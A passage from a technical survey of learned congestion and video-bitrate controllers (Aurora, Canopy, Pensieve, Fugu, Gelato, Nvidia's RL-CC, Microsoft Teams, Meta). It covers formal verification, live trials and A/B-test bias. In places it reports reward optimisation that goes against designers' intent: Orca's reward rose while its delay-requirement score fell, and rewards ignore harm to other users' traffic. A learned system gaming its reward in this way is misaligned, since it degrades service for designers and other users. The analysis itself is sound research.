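*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) extended the method to runs of any length. If no five decisions in a row can all break a requirement, whatever the starting point, the controller cannot keep breaking it forever. The paper used this argument to prove that Aurora eventually slows down under poor conditions. It also proved that Aurora eventually speeds up under excellent conditions, which contradicts the earlier result on what appears to be the same requirement. The two groups may have checked differently trained networks, which could explain the contradiction because a proof covers only the exact network given to the solver.

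Amir and colleagues found that several copies of Aurora with about the same training reward failed on different kinds of input. Some failed to slow down when past loss had varied by a large enough ratio, and others when past loss had exceeded a certain level. This is a clear case of underspecification, because the copies could not be distinguished by their training reward.

Verification can also help show whether more training would fix a fault. Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora after each of seven rounds of training. It met two of their four requirements after the first round and never met the other two. They suspect that the reward penalises some kinds of bad behaviour heavily enough for Aurora to learn to avoid them quickly, but not others.

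The result of a check also depends on the range of inputs it covers. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small changes in the measurements could make another variant of Aurora switch between speeding up and slowing down when it should not. All three requirements held over 70% of each input's range but failed over the full range. This variant had nine inputs, so 70% of each range covers only $0.7^9$, or about 4%, of the possible combinations. Many of the remaining combinations may never occur on a real link, but the proof does not cover those that do.

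### Training with certificates

If a finished controller fails such a check, its designer may have to start again. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the Canopy paper, therefore checks the controller during training. One of its requirements is that the window must not grow after several steps of long queueing delay or shrink after several steps of short delay.

An exact check at every training step would take too long, so Canopy passes whole intervals through the neural network. In the example above, when $q$ is between 0.75 and 1, $h_1$ is between 1.5 and 2 and $h_2$ is between 1 and 2, so the output must be between −1.25 and 0.25. This doesn't prove the requirement, because the upper limit combines the largest $h_1$ with the smallest $h_2$, which never occur at the same delay. If we split the range at 0.875 and repeat the calculation, the upper limits for the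 two halves are 0 and −0.25, which proves the requirement.

The intervals also give a score for partial success. Five sixths of the interval from −1.25 to 0.25 lies at or below zero, so the unsplit check scores 0.83. Canopy's training reward is three quarters Orca's original reward and one quarter this score.

To evaluate Canopy, Yang and colleagues split the range of delays into 50 pieces at every step. For long delays, they could certify 54 to 69% of the pieces on average for Canopy, compared with 24 to 44% for Orca. For short delays, they could certify 67 to 75% for Canopy and 14 to 43% for Orca. Canopy's guarantee therefore covers only part of the input range. Each certificate also covers changes in delay alone, with the other inputs held at their measured values. A piece without a certificate may still be safe, since the intervals overestimate the range of outputs.

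In emulation with buffers of 5 BDP, Canopy had a 95th-percentile queueing delay 29 to 78% lower than Orca's, although it used 7.5% less bandwidth on highly variable links. Yang and colleagues trained another version of Canopy to keep its window nearly constant when the delay reading changes by up to 5%. Random errors of that size lowered Orca's utilisation by up to 18%, but this version's by no more than 2%.

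During Orca's ordinary training, its reward rose while its score on the delay requirement fell. Optimising the reward made the controller worse at something its designers presumably wanted, but the reward curve alone would have looked like steady progress.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Adversarial testing finds only the kind of damage that the adversary's reward measures, and formal verification checks only the requirements that someone has written. The requirements for Aurora and Canopy all concern how one flow responds to its own loss and delay, so a controller could meet every one of them and still starve competing flows of bandwidth. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) trained more than 100 Aurora agents, all with one sender on one link, so their training did not cover competition between flows either.

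A requirement that is reasonable for a flow running alone can make sharing worse. Canopy requires that a controller not increase its window when delays are long. If the controller shares a link with a Cubic flow that keeps the buffer full, delays stay long, so the controller would not be allowed to increase its window, however small its share of the bandwidth.

Designers can write a requirement about sharing if the controller observes something about the other users. Zangooei and colleagues also checked CMARS, a learned program that divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users and receives the other groups' demand as an input. They required that CMARS not give one group substantially more capacity when demand from the other groups rises, and the solver found violations.

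Aurora has no such input, only ratios and slopes, so two Aurora flows in the same queue can have identical inputs while one sends nine times as fast as the other. Both then change their rates by the same percentage, and the nine-to-one split remains. Checking the neural network's output for one flow at a time would not reveal this. The check would also need a second flow and a model of the shared link, and Yang and colleagues note that modelling a controller's environment generally requires strong assumptions.

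## Trials on the live Internet

A trial on the live Internet, unlike a solver or a trained adversary, can expose faults that no designer thought to look for. But the network conditions are largely unknown, so the cause of a bad result often stays unclear.

Most of the public evidence comes from two projects at Stanford University. Pantheon tested congestion controllers until 2020. Puffer has collected far more live data, but it tests bitrate controllers, which choose the quality of streamed video rather than the sending rate. Researchers train many of these much like learned congestion controllers, with a reward and simulated network conditions.

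### Rankings that changed with the path

Yan and colleagues built Pantheon so that researchers could run each other's controllers over the same real Internet paths. They placed computers on cellular and wired networks in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, Colombia, India and China, on a Wi-Fi network in Nepal, and in data centres in London, Iowa, Tokyo and Sydney. In 2018 Pantheon had 15 controllers, including Cubic, BBR, Vivace, one of Remy's controllers and PCC Allegro.

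Several times a week, the software put the controllers in random order and ran them in turn until each had run ten times, or three times on cellular paths. In the simplest test, one flow sent as fast as it could for 30 seconds. In others, several flows started and stopped at set times. All the traffic passed through a tunnel that logged when each packet left and arrived. Yan and colleagues checked whether the tunnel distorted the results by running Cubic, BBR and Vegas 50 times inside it and 50 times outside, and found no significant difference.

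No controller did well everywhere. On a cellular path from Brazil to Colombia, Allegro reached about 80% of the best throughput, but its delay was 20 times the lowest. On a cellular path from Stanford to a data centre in California, it had the lowest delay but only 52% of the best throughput. Sprout, which one of Pantheon's designers had built by hand for American cellular networks, did well on one of those networks but poorly on other paths.

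Results also varied with the direction of the traffic and the day of the test. When the device in Colombia was downloading, a version of Cubic that runs over Google's QUIC protocol had higher throughput and lower delay than Vegas. When the device was uploading, Vegas had slightly lower throughput but only a ninth of the delay. When Yan and colleagues repeated the download test two days later, Vegas had 23% less throughput and less than half its earlier delay. Cubic and Allegro, which had clearly differed in the first test, performed the same.

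These results make it hard to trust the single-path live test that designers often add at the end of a paper. With enough paths and days to choose from, almost any controller could look good in at least one test. Yan and colleagues also advise retesting every controller whenever one is retested, because the path may have changed since the earlier tests.

Adding competing flows changed the rankings only modestly, which is mildly reassuring about the many evaluations that used one flow. But Pantheon's competing flows always ran the same controller, so its tests could not show whether a learned controller starves Cubic or yields to it.

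### Three Allegro flows between Tokyo and Sydney

Rankings by total throughput and delay can also hide how the flows divide that throughput. In one set of Pantheon tests, three Allegro flows ran between Google data centres in Tokyo and Sydney, and their throughputs were in the ratio 32:4:1. The fastest flow had 86% of the total and the slowest less than 3%. Jain's index for this split is

$$\frac{(32+4+1)^2}{3\,(32^2+4^2+1^2)} = 0.44,$$

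not far above the minimum of 0.33 for three flows. Yan and colleagues point out that this seems to contradict the fairness results in the original PCC paper.

Allegro's utility function is unlikely to be the cause, because its designers proved that senders using it have a single stable outcome, with equal rates. The flows may not have reached that outcome. Light in a fibre takes about 80 milliseconds to travel from Tokyo to Sydney and back. Each of Allegro's rate decisions takes about eight RTTs, or more than 0.6 seconds on this path, so a flow that joins late in a short test makes few of them. Arun and colleagues later showed that uneven random loss can also starve an Allegro flow, but flows between the same two data centres probably met similar loss. The Pantheon paper doesn't investigate the cause.

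### Indigo and training on calibrated emulators

Yan and colleagues also used Pantheon to train a controller of their own, Indigo, which performed better. Indigo learns by imitation instead of from a reward. It imitates an "oracle", a program that knows the emulated link and therefore the best congestion window for it. On a simple link, the best window is the BDP per flow. On an emulator with a limited buffer and random loss, the researchers searched near that value for the fixed window that worked best.

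During training, Indigo's neural network controls a flow on an emulated link. The oracle then labels each situation the network encountered with the action that would have brought the window closest to the ideal, and the training program adjusts the network to match the labels. Yan (2020), in *Practical Machine Learning for Sequential Decision Problems on the Internet*, lists the five possible actions: halve the window, double it, add ten packets, remove ten, or leave it unchanged. With imitation, the designer doesn't have to set weights for throughput and delay, but the choice of ideal window then serves as the objective. Yan notes that these fixed windows do not adequately capture links that change quickly.

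On two wired paths, from Mexico to California and from Brazil to Colombia, no other controller beat Indigo on both throughput and delay. On a path within India, three Indigo flows started ten seconds apart and shared the bandwidth fairly in the run the paper plots. So a learned controller can do well on paths it wasn't trained on. The evidence that Indigo shares fairly is thin, though. Yan and colleagues conclude only that it does so "at least in some cases", and Agarwal and colleagues later found that it shared bandwidth unfairly on emulated links.

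Indigo also provides a fairly clean test of how training conditions affect performance. One version trained only on 24 idealised links with unlimited buffers and no loss, while the other also trained on emulators that the researchers had calibrated to match real paths. On the real paths, the second version always did at least as well as the first and sometimes better. Both versions used the same learning method, so the improvement came from the more realistic training links.

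This would have been hard to see from simulation alone. Yan reports that Indigo had the best ratio of throughput to delay on 175 of 210 simulated networks, but these also had unlimited buffers and no loss, and most of their speeds and delays were within the range of the idealised training links. The same simulations did show that Indigo depends heavily on its estimate of queueing delay. Without that input, its average score fell from 0.53 to −0.11, much further than it did without any other input.

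Yan and colleagues no longer run experiments on Pantheon, and the latest result on its website dates from April 2020. They now direct researchers to Puffer, which also accepts congestion controllers for tests with video traffic.

### Puffer's randomised trial

Stanford's *Puffer* is a website that streams American television for free. Its server cuts each channel into chunks of about two seconds and encodes every chunk in ten versions, from about 200 kilobits per second to about 5,500. A bitrate controller picks which version of the next chunk to send. Larger versions of a chunk look better but take longer to arrive. The viewer's browser stores chunks that have arrived but not yet played, and playback stalls if it runs out of them.

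Puffer randomly assigns each visit to a bitrate controller without telling the viewer which one (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, *Learning in situ*, 2020). Between January 2019 and February 2020, it streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 registered users. The main comparison covered 637,189 streams over eight months of that period, all using BBR as the congestion controller.

BBA, the simplest of the five controllers, is a rule based only on how much video the browser has stored, and it allows larger chunks when more is stored. MPC predicts throughput from the last five chunks and plans the next five to maximise a stated objective, and RobustMPC does the same with more cautious predictions. Pensieve is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Fugu, which the Puffer team designed, uses MPC's planning with a learned predictor.

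| Controller | Time stalled | Picture quality (dB) | Variation in quality (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 | 0.74 |
| MPC | 0.22% | 16.61 | 0.79 |
| BBA | 0.19% | 16.56 | 1.11 |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 | 1.05 |
| RobustMPC | 0.12% | 16.01 | 0.98 |

Only Fugu both stalled less and had better picture quality than BBA. Picture quality was measured by SSIM, which compares the compressed picture with the original, on a logarithmic scale. MPC had slightly better picture quality than BBA but stalled more, while Pensieve and RobustMPC stalled less but had worse picture quality.

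Yan and colleagues also ran the controllers in an emulator that replayed recorded broadband speeds. In the emulator, Pensieve stalled the least and MPC had the best picture quality, and almost every controller offered a reasonable compromise between stalling and picture quality. The controllers ranked differently on the live Internet.

### Pensieve's reward and its published gains

Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, defined the reward for a video of $N$ chunks as

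$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} q(R_n) \;-\; \mu\sum_{n=1}^{N} T_n \;-\; \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} \left|q(R_{n+1}) - q(R_n)\right|.$$

$R_n$ is the bitrate of chunk $n$, $q$ converts it to a quality score, and $T_n$ is how many seconds playback stalls while the chunk downloads. The last sum penalises changes in quality. In the simplest of three versions, $q$ is the bitrate in Mbps and $\mu$ is 4.3.

With these numbers, a second of stalling subtracts as many points as a whole chunk adds at the test video's highest bitrate, 4.3 Mbps. If a player moves from 1.2 to 2.85 Mbps, the first chunk adds 1.65 more points, but the penalty for the change is also 1.65, so the move raises the score only from the second chunk. If it also causes a one-second stall, the player needs three more chunks at the higher bitrate to make up the loss.

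Mao and colleagues trained Pensieve in a simulator that could play through 100 hours of video in ten minutes. The simulator replayed speeds recorded on American broadband and Norwegian mobile networks, excluding recordings that averaged 6 Mbps or more. On held-back recordings, Pensieve's average reward was 12 to 25% higher than that of the best existing controller. Pensieve also did best on three live networks, where the researchers loaded a roughly three-minute video ten times with each controller.

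Pensieve had no such lead on Puffer, partly because bitrate is an imperfect measure of what viewers see. A still face needs far fewer bits than a football match, so the same bitrate can give a good picture or a poor one. Using bitrate to stand in for picture quality is an ontological error in Pan and colleagues' terms. Pensieve had the second-highest average bitrate in the trial but only the fourth-best picture quality.

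The comparison was also somewhat unfair to Pensieve, because only the other four controllers had the SSIM of every version of the upcoming chunks. According to a note on Puffer's website, Puffer uses SSIM both as the quality measure inside its other bitrate controllers and to judge their performance. Yan and colleagues could not adapt Pensieve to SSIM, and they accept that a version with these values might do better.

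But the wrong measure of quality may not be the whole explanation, because Pensieve may not have led even on its own reward. BBA had a higher average bitrate. It also stalled for 0.02 percentage points more of the time, but that is only 0.4 milliseconds per two-second chunk, which a bitrate advantage of 0.002 Mbps would outweigh. Pensieve could still have scored higher by changing bitrate less often, but the paper does not report how often either scheme did so. If Pensieve did not score higher, it also failed to generalise.

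### Why small gains are hard to detect

The difference in stalling between Pensieve and BBA may be due to chance. Only 4% of streams stalled, and viewing times varied enormously, so a few bad connections or very long sessions could change a controller's average. Even with at least 2.5 years of video for each controller, the 95% confidence intervals for time stalled ranged from ±13% to ±21% of the measured value.

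Yan and colleagues estimate that it takes about two years of streamed video to reliably distinguish two controllers whose true performance differs by 15%. Pensieve's live tests ran each controller for a total of about half an hour on each network. In his dissertation, Yan plots the same trial after one day, one week, one month and eight months, and warns that an apparent benefit in too little data can be pure noise. A large production test of a similar controller at Facebook found no change in stalling beyond statistical noise.

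This does not mean that Pensieve's published gains were due to chance, because they came mainly from emulation, where every controller faced the same recorded speeds and chance played a much smaller part. The gains were also in the combined reward, so they are not directly comparable with time stalled. The doubt is whether the recordings represented the networks that viewers use, and more tests on the same recordings would not resolve it.

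Noise also limits what a controller can learn from live use. Reinforcement learning works by varying an action slightly and measuring whether the reward changes. If a difference of 15% takes years of video to detect, training this way on real viewers would be extremely slow unless very many took part.

### The same objective with different training data

Fugu avoids that problem by training its neural network to predict how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive, which the server can check seconds later. The neural network gives a probability for each range of times, and the planner uses these to choose chunks that maximise SSIM minus both the change in SSIM and 100 times the seconds stalled. The Puffer team retrained the neural network every day on data from the site, but versions up to 11 months old did just as well.

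Fugu stalled about a third less than BBA and had slightly better picture quality. Viewers assigned to Fugu stayed 5 to 9% longer on average than those assigned to the other controllers. This whole increase came from sessions of more than three hours, and Yan and colleagues do not fully understand it.

The strongest evidence about training conditions comes from a second Fugu, trained in the emulator instead of on the site. It had the same objective and design as the original, but on live traffic it did far worse than every other controller in the trial, including the original. A better objective could not have fixed this, since the original did well with the same one.

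In January 2020, the Puffer team tested a version of Pensieve trained on network speeds recorded during real Puffer sessions. It did better than the original but significantly worse than BBA and Fugu, so unrepresentative training recordings do not fully explain the original's poor results.

A recording of speeds also doesn't capture how speed depends on the size of a download. Pensieve's simulator assumes that every download uses the full recorded speed, whatever its size. Mao and colleagues found that small chunks downloaded more slowly than large ones on the same link, because TCP slows down after an idle period. They had to turn off this slowdown on the server to make the simulator accurate. Fugu's predictor takes the size of the proposed chunk as an input, and its predictions were much less accurate without that input.

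### Gelato and the balance of training data

Training in a simulator can still work. In *Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming*, Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a controller called Gelato with reinforcement learning, in simulations based on speeds recorded at Puffer. Its reward uses SSIM instead of bitrate, with weights taken from Fugu's objective.

Patel and colleagues noticed that most of the recordings came from fast connections, where choosing a bitrate is easy. Fewer than 6.5% had speeds below the average bitrate of the highest-quality video. A controller trained on randomly chosen recordings therefore gets little practice with the connections that cause most stalls. Their tool, Plume, groups the recordings by features such as average speed and variability, and has the training program sample the groups about equally.

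Gelato ran on Puffer for a year from October 2022, in a comparison that covered 58.9 years of video. The version trained with Plume stalled 78% less than Fugu and 81% less than BBA, and its picture quality was 0.12 dB higher than Fugu's and 0.15 dB higher than BBA's. It was the first controller on Puffer with statistically significant improvements in both stalling and quality.

Patel and colleagues also ran a version of Gelato trained on randomly drawn recordings. It stalled 45% less than CausalSim, an earlier controller tuned by simulation, while the Plume version stalled 75% less. The two Gelato versions had almost the same picture quality. Rebalancing the training data, without changing the reward, therefore removed more than half of the remaining stalls.

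Both Gelato and the retrained Pensieve had trained in simulation on Puffer's recordings, but Gelato did well even without rebalancing, while Pensieve did not. Gelato's reward used SSIM instead of bitrate, which may have helped, but Gelato also had a different neural network and more inputs, including the SSIM of upcoming chunks. The two trials therefore can't show how much Pensieve's reward alone hurt its performance.

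### One live site can mislead too

Puffer streams from one server at Stanford to viewers in the United States. *Into the Wild* (Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Puffer's results hold elsewhere. The group, at ETH Zürich, put servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai and paid 11,156 people in 93 countries to watch video. They compared BBA, Fugu and the two versions of Gelato, which they call Maguro (with Plume) and Unagi (without).

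Both versions of Gelato stalled less than Fugu on Puffer, but 3.8 and 3.6 times as much on the new servers. BBA, which came last on Puffer, stalled about as little as Fugu on the new servers, though its picture quality was worse. In São Paulo, both versions of Gelato stalled more than 3% of the time.

Gelato's objective doesn't easily explain this. With Fugu's weights, each extra percentage point of time stalled lowers the score by two points per two-second chunk, while the controllers' average picture quality differed by less than one point. Gelato's designers compress large penalties to make training more stable, so a ten-second stall carries a penalty only about 3.5 times as large as a one-second stall. The reward therefore penalises long stalls less than Fugu's objective does, but it is still higher when there are fewer of them. Gelato was probably scoring badly on its own objective,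 on networks unlike those where Puffer had made its recordings.

Hoffman and colleagues suspect that Puffer's audience has also become less varied. The original Fugu, without retraining, stalled about half as much in February 2025 as in February 2019. They suggest that viewers with poor connections gave up on the site, leaving those for whom it worked well. Faster home connections could have produced the same trend. If Hoffman and colleagues are right, Puffer's recordings include too few bad connections for both training and testing. Paying people to watch avoids the problem, because they stay whether or not the video stalls.

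The study collected only 510 hours of video, or about five days per controller, whereas Yan and colleagues recommend two years for detecting a 15% difference. Detecting a nearly fourfold difference takes much less data, so the overall result is fairly convincing. The comparisons within one city are weaker, especially in Mumbai, where all four controllers together had only 20 hours. The average viewer also watched for less than three minutes, so the start of a stream affects the results more than it does on Puffer.

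Researchers still rely heavily on recordings and simulators. *ReForge* (2026) uses a language model to revise bitrate controllers and takes its main results from a simulator. It then checks these results in a real video player, but over an emulated link with no added latency or packet loss. *NSMA* (2026) argues that the names and summary statistics of datasets do not predict how hard it will be for a controller to generalise between them. If so, it would be hard to tell in advance whether a new test site is different enough to be informative.

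### Effects on other traffic

None of the Puffer trials could detect a reward that harms other people's traffic. Pensieve, Fugu and Gelato all maximise one viewer's experience, and Puffer records only that viewer's video. Yan and colleagues note that Fugu does not consider the joint experience of several viewers who share a bottleneck.

A bitrate controller affects other traffic less directly than a congestion controller does, because BBR decides how fast each chunk is sent. But larger chunks occupy the link for longer. On a 10 Mbps home connection with no other traffic, a two-second chunk takes 0.4 seconds to download at 2 Mbps and 1.1 seconds at 5.5 Mbps, so the higher bitrate keeps the link busy 55% of the time instead of 20%. The controller's scores for picture quality and stalling would not change if this disrupted someone else's video call on the same connection.

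## Learned controllers in commercial use

The effect on other people's traffic, which Puffer cannot measure, matters more when a company deploys a learned controller to millions of customers. The best-documented case is Microsoft Teams, which had a learned bandwidth estimator in production by October 2025. Meta reported in 2019 that it had tested a learned bitrate controller on more than 30 million video streams. In 2024 it reported that small learned models were adjusting the hand-written estimator in its video calls. Nvidia built a learned congestion controller for data centres, but the built-in controllers it documents for its network cards appear to be hand-designed. Companies seldom publish which controllers they use, or for how much of their traffic, so there may well be other deployments.

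### Fitting Nvidia's controller onto a network card

In the data centres that Nvidia's controller is meant for, each server's network card decides how fast its flows send. Round trips take about 10 microseconds, so the card has to respond to each measurement within about 2 microseconds. When Tessler and colleagues first ran their controller on real cards, each decision took about 400 microseconds. They compared it with two hand-designed controllers: DCQCN, which slows down when switches mark packets as a sign of congestion, and Google's Swift, which responds to delay. With two senders, the learned controller still used 86% of the link, close to the 89% that each of the others used. With 2,000 senders, it used 72%, against 78% for DCQCN and 83% for Swift.

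Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*, describe a faster version called RL-CC. They kept the reward, which has its optimum at equal rates, but made it ignore RTT inflation below a threshold $\beta$:

$$r_i = -\left(\text{target} - \max(k_i - \beta,\,0)\,\sqrt{x_i}\right)^2.$$

As before, $x_i$ is the flow's rate and $k_i$ is its RTT divided by the base RTT. The researchers added $\beta$, which they set to 1.5, because packets from different flows sometimes collide by chance. These collisions lengthen round trips, which had made flows slow down even when the link had room.

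The threshold also fixes a flaw in the original reward, which flows with a low target could maximize while part of the link was idle. Without a queue, $k_i$ is 1, so the second term is zero and the reward stays below its maximum whatever the sending rate. Flows can now reach the maximum only if they build a queue that adds a delay of at least half the base RTT.

Tessler and colleagues trained their controller in two to three hours on a computer with an ordinary processor and one graphics card. Running it on a network card was harder, because the neural network had 2,753 weights and the card's processors have only hundreds of bytes of memory for such a program and no floating-point arithmetic. Fuhrer and colleagues shrank the neural network and converted it to whole numbers, after which each decision took 450 microseconds. They then replaced its memory component with a short window of recent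 measurements, which reduced the time to 17 microseconds.

To make the controller faster, they replaced the neural network with *decision trees* that imitate it. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. They ran the trained network in simulation, recorded its inputs and outputs, and fitted trees to the recordings, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The final controller adds up the outputs of at most ten trees, each no more than four questions deep, and runs in 0.9 microseconds.

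In a simulator that allowed both versions 2 microseconds per decision, the trees and the neural network performed almost identically. On seven real cards with 64 flows, the neural network, which took 17 microseconds per decision, delivered 31% of the link's capacity and lost about 60,000 packets per flow. The trees delivered 86% and lost fewer than two packets per flow. Both versions had the same reward and made nearly the same decisions, so most of the difference came from the delay in making them. A wrong assumption about the sender's hardware can therefore harm a controller as much as a wrong assumption about the link.

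### RL-CC against DCQCN and Swift

Fuhrer and colleagues then tested the trees on 64 servers joined by 100-gigabit links. In the "many to one" tests, the servers all sent to a single receiver, and in the "all to all" tests, every server sent to every other server. The table shows the average number of packets lost per flow.

| Test | DCQCN | Swift | RL-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many to one, 128 flows | 886.4 | 0 | 0 |
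| Many to one, 4,096 flows | 25.7 | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| All to all, 64 flows | 225.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All to all, 2,048 flows | 26.7 | 6.5 | 1.2 |

With many senders and one receiver, DCQCN delivered slightly more data than RL-CC, but with far longer delays. With all servers sending to each other, RL-CC delivered more data than DCQCN, with shorter delays. In a separate test on seven servers, bursts of short flows interrupted a few long ones. RL-CC let the short flows through faster than either alternative, and its long flows recovered more of the link afterwards. In a standard benchmark, RL-CC had the lowest latency at every message size except 32 bytes, where it reacted too quickly and slowed down unnecessarily.

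These results on real hardware are good, but they have gaps. Google's implementation of Swift was not available, so Fuhrer and colleagues wrote their own. They also don't report a figure for how evenly the flows shared the links, which would have been useful because sharing became much less even in the earlier simulations as the number of flows grew.

The researchers also tested what RL-CC had learned by giving it nine combinations of past and present conditions. When a link goes from underused to congested, RL-CC cuts its rate by 11%, but if the congestion continues, it cuts by only 6%. When a link has just gone from underused to the target level, RL-CC cuts its rate by 8%, although the link is not yet congested. This makes sense if the other flows are still speeding up, as copies of RL-CC would be. RL-CC both increases and decreases its rate multiplicatively, and Chiu and Jain had shown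 that this cannot equalise rates when all flows apply the same factor. RL-CC avoids that result because its factor depends partly on the flow's own rate.

It is unclear whether RL-CC reached customers. In 2021 Tessler and colleagues wrote that their algorithm "is being productized" for some of the world's largest data centres. Merritt, in *The Data Center's Traffic Cop*, a post on Nvidia's blog, promised it "soon". But Nvidia's *Congestion Control Infrastructure*, a documentation page for its network cards, lists only two built-in controllers, DCQCN and ZTR-RTT. Nvidia's *ZTR-RTT Congestion Control Algorithm Overview v1.0* names ZTR-RTT as the default. Nvidia's *ZTR-RTT CC Algorithm* describes it as using additive increase and multiplicative decrease, based mainly on measured RTTs, and does not mention learning. Customers can load their own controllers onto the cards, so some may use RL-CC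 privately.

### One owner for all the senders

Nvidia chose a setting in which flows can share bandwidth much more easily than on the public Internet. A company that owns all the servers in a data centre can install the same controller on every one, whereas Winstein and Balakrishnan had to assume that every endpoint would run the same algorithm. All flows then follow the same rule linking their rate to congestion, and there are no Cubic flows from other parties to starve or yield to.

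A bad controller also harms the company that chose it. If one flow takes too much bandwidth, it usually takes it from another of the company's own applications. The company can measure that loss, has a reason to care about it, and can change the controller everywhere.

Some of the problem remains. A public cloud rents its servers to customers who compete for the same links. During a gradual rollout, the old and new controllers share switches, and Fuhrer and colleagues report no test of the two together. Congestion can also harm flows that do not cross the congested link. NVIDIA explains that packets headed for an idle port can get stuck in a switch behind packets waiting for a busy one.

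### Microsoft Teams and a reward based on human ratings

A video call usually shares a home or office connection with other people's traffic. The receiver's software estimates how much bandwidth is available, and the sender sets its audio and video bitrates to match, so the estimator largely acts as a congestion controller. In the 2019 paper *Reinforcement learning for bandwidth estimation and congestion control in real-time communications*, Microsoft researchers Fang, Ellis and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a controller for this task outside production.

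*Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation* (Khairy, Mittag and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that reached Teams, where it serves millions of people a day. Its reward is a weighted average of predicted audio and video quality.

The predictions are based on human ratings. Raters scored audio and video from calls on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained large models to predict those scores. For audio, they had run the calls through emulated networks with faults such as bursts of packet loss. The large models were too slow to run during a call, and the audio model needed the raw sound, which raised privacy concerns. The researchers therefore trained smaller models to reproduce the large models' scores from statistics such as jitter, frame rate and the length of freezes. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.97 for audio and 0.998 for video.

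This reward is much closer to what callers want than throughput minus delay is. It could still fail to match their opinions if the new estimator produced conditions unlike those the raters had judged, so Microsoft also collected ratings from callers. In an A/B test, which randomly assigned users to the old or new estimator, the new one reduced the share of calls that users rated poor by 11.41%.

Khairy and colleagues trained the estimator on about a million logged calls, all of which had used Microsoft's older, hand-written estimator. They did not let it experiment on live calls, because bad estimates would have spoiled them, and they tested it on some users before releasing it widely. They mention one exception, OnRL (2020), a controller for mobile video calls that kept learning while in use, within a restricted range of actions and under tight safeguards. They consider that approach too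 risky for a service as large and varied as Teams.

Training from logs protects callers, but it limits what the estimator can learn about other traffic. The logs record how competing flows responded to the old estimator, and those flows might respond differently to a more aggressive one. Sage's offline training had the same weakness. The reward doesn't correct for this, because it counts only one caller's call quality. If two people in a flat are on separate calls and one call takes bandwidth from the other, the first call's reward can rise while the second caller's picture freezes. The 11.41% improvement also excludes any harm to other traffic on callers' links.

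### Meta's learned adjustments to a hand-written estimator

Meta was more cautious with its own video calls, keeping a hand-written estimator in control and using learned models to adjust it. Meta (2024) describes two of these models. One uses the past ten seconds of measurements to classify packet loss as random or caused by congestion. The other predicts congestion a few seconds ahead, so that a call can send less data before the picture freezes.

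Engineers tune the estimator's settings in simulation for each type of network and store them on a server, which sends them to the app when a call starts. This lets engineers change a bad setting without waiting for users to update the app. Meta reports small but statistically significant reductions in dropped connections and frozen video, and describes no failure found after launch.

The model that classifies losses poses more risk to other traffic. When it labels a loss as random, the call holds its bitrate, raises it faster on high-bandwidth links, and sends extra packets so the receiver can reconstruct missing ones. This is sensible on a poor wireless link, but if the loss came from a full buffer, the call adds load just as a competing Cubic flow is cutting back.

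Meta has no sure way to detect that mistake in production. Its engineers can check a prediction of congestion a few seconds later, but they write that the true cause of a past packet loss is unavailable. All the results Meta lists are for its own calls, so a wrong judgement that took bandwidth from someone else's download could appear as an improvement.

### Meta's bitrate controller and mvfst-rl

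*Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes ABRL, Meta's learned bitrate controller, which chose the quality of videos on Facebook's website. Two of Pensieve's three designers worked on it. The team trained ABRL in a simulator on more than 100,000 recordings from real viewing sessions. Its reward, which has five adjustable constants, rises with bitrate and falls with stalling.

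To help set the constants in the reward, the designers trained controllers with 64 random settings, measured how each behaved on recordings held back from training, and used the results to pick better settings to try. They looked for the highest video quality with at most 5% more stalling than the existing controller. Judging each reward by the behaviour it produced is a good defence against misweighting, but it can only balance the quantities the designers measured, which did not include other people's traffic.

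Before release, Mao and colleagues replaced the neural network with a formula that engineers could read. The formula adds a multiple of the predicted bandwidth, a multiple of the amount of video already stored, and a constant. The player then picks the largest version of the next chunk that fits under the total. In simulation, replacing the network increased stalling by 0.8% on average and by 8.9% at the 95th percentile. Training such a formula directly gave worse results than the old controller, so the neural network was useful even though it never ran on viewers' computers.

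In a one-week A/B test, ABRL raised the average bitrate by 1.6% and reduced stalls by 0.4%. Mao and colleagues consider even gains this small worthwhile, given how much video Facebook serves. On connections slower than 500 kilobits per second, the bitrate rose by 5.9% and stalls fell by 2.4%. Higher-bitrate video also leaves the least room for other users on these slow connections, but Mao and colleagues did not measure that effect.

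Meta also experimented with a full congestion controller, described in *MVFST-RL* (Sivakumar, Delalleau and colleagues, 2019). The team built it into the company's production code for QUIC, a newer transport protocol, but tested it only on emulated links. The sender kept transmitting while the neural network computed its next decision. When the sender instead had to wait 50 milliseconds for each decision, it sent 11.4% less data.

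The controller balanced throughput and delay reasonably well on the six emulated networks it had trained on. It did poorly on a seventh, which had an RTT of 20 milliseconds and a one-packet buffer. The training networks all had RTTs of at least 54 milliseconds and buffers of at least 14 packets, so this looks like a generalisation failure. Sivakumar and colleagues hoped to run a production trial in the future.

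### How A/B tests misjudge a congestion controller

Microsoft and Meta both relied on A/B tests, which can leave out the effect on people who use other services, as in the cases above. These tests can also misjudge the effect on the company's own users, because the treatment and control groups may compete for the same links.

Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, separate three quantities. Let $\mu_T(p)$ be the average result for users of the new version when a fraction $p$ of users have it, and $\mu_C(p)$ the average for everyone else. Then

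$$\text{A/B result} = \mu_T(p) - \mu_C(p),$$
$$\text{total effect} = \mu_T(1) - \mu_C(0),$$
$$\text{spillover} = \mu_C(p) - \mu_C(0).$$

A company considering a full rollout wants to know the total effect of moving every user to the new version. Spillover is the new version's effect on people who still have the old one. Spang and colleagues relate it to the harm that Ware and colleagues measure.

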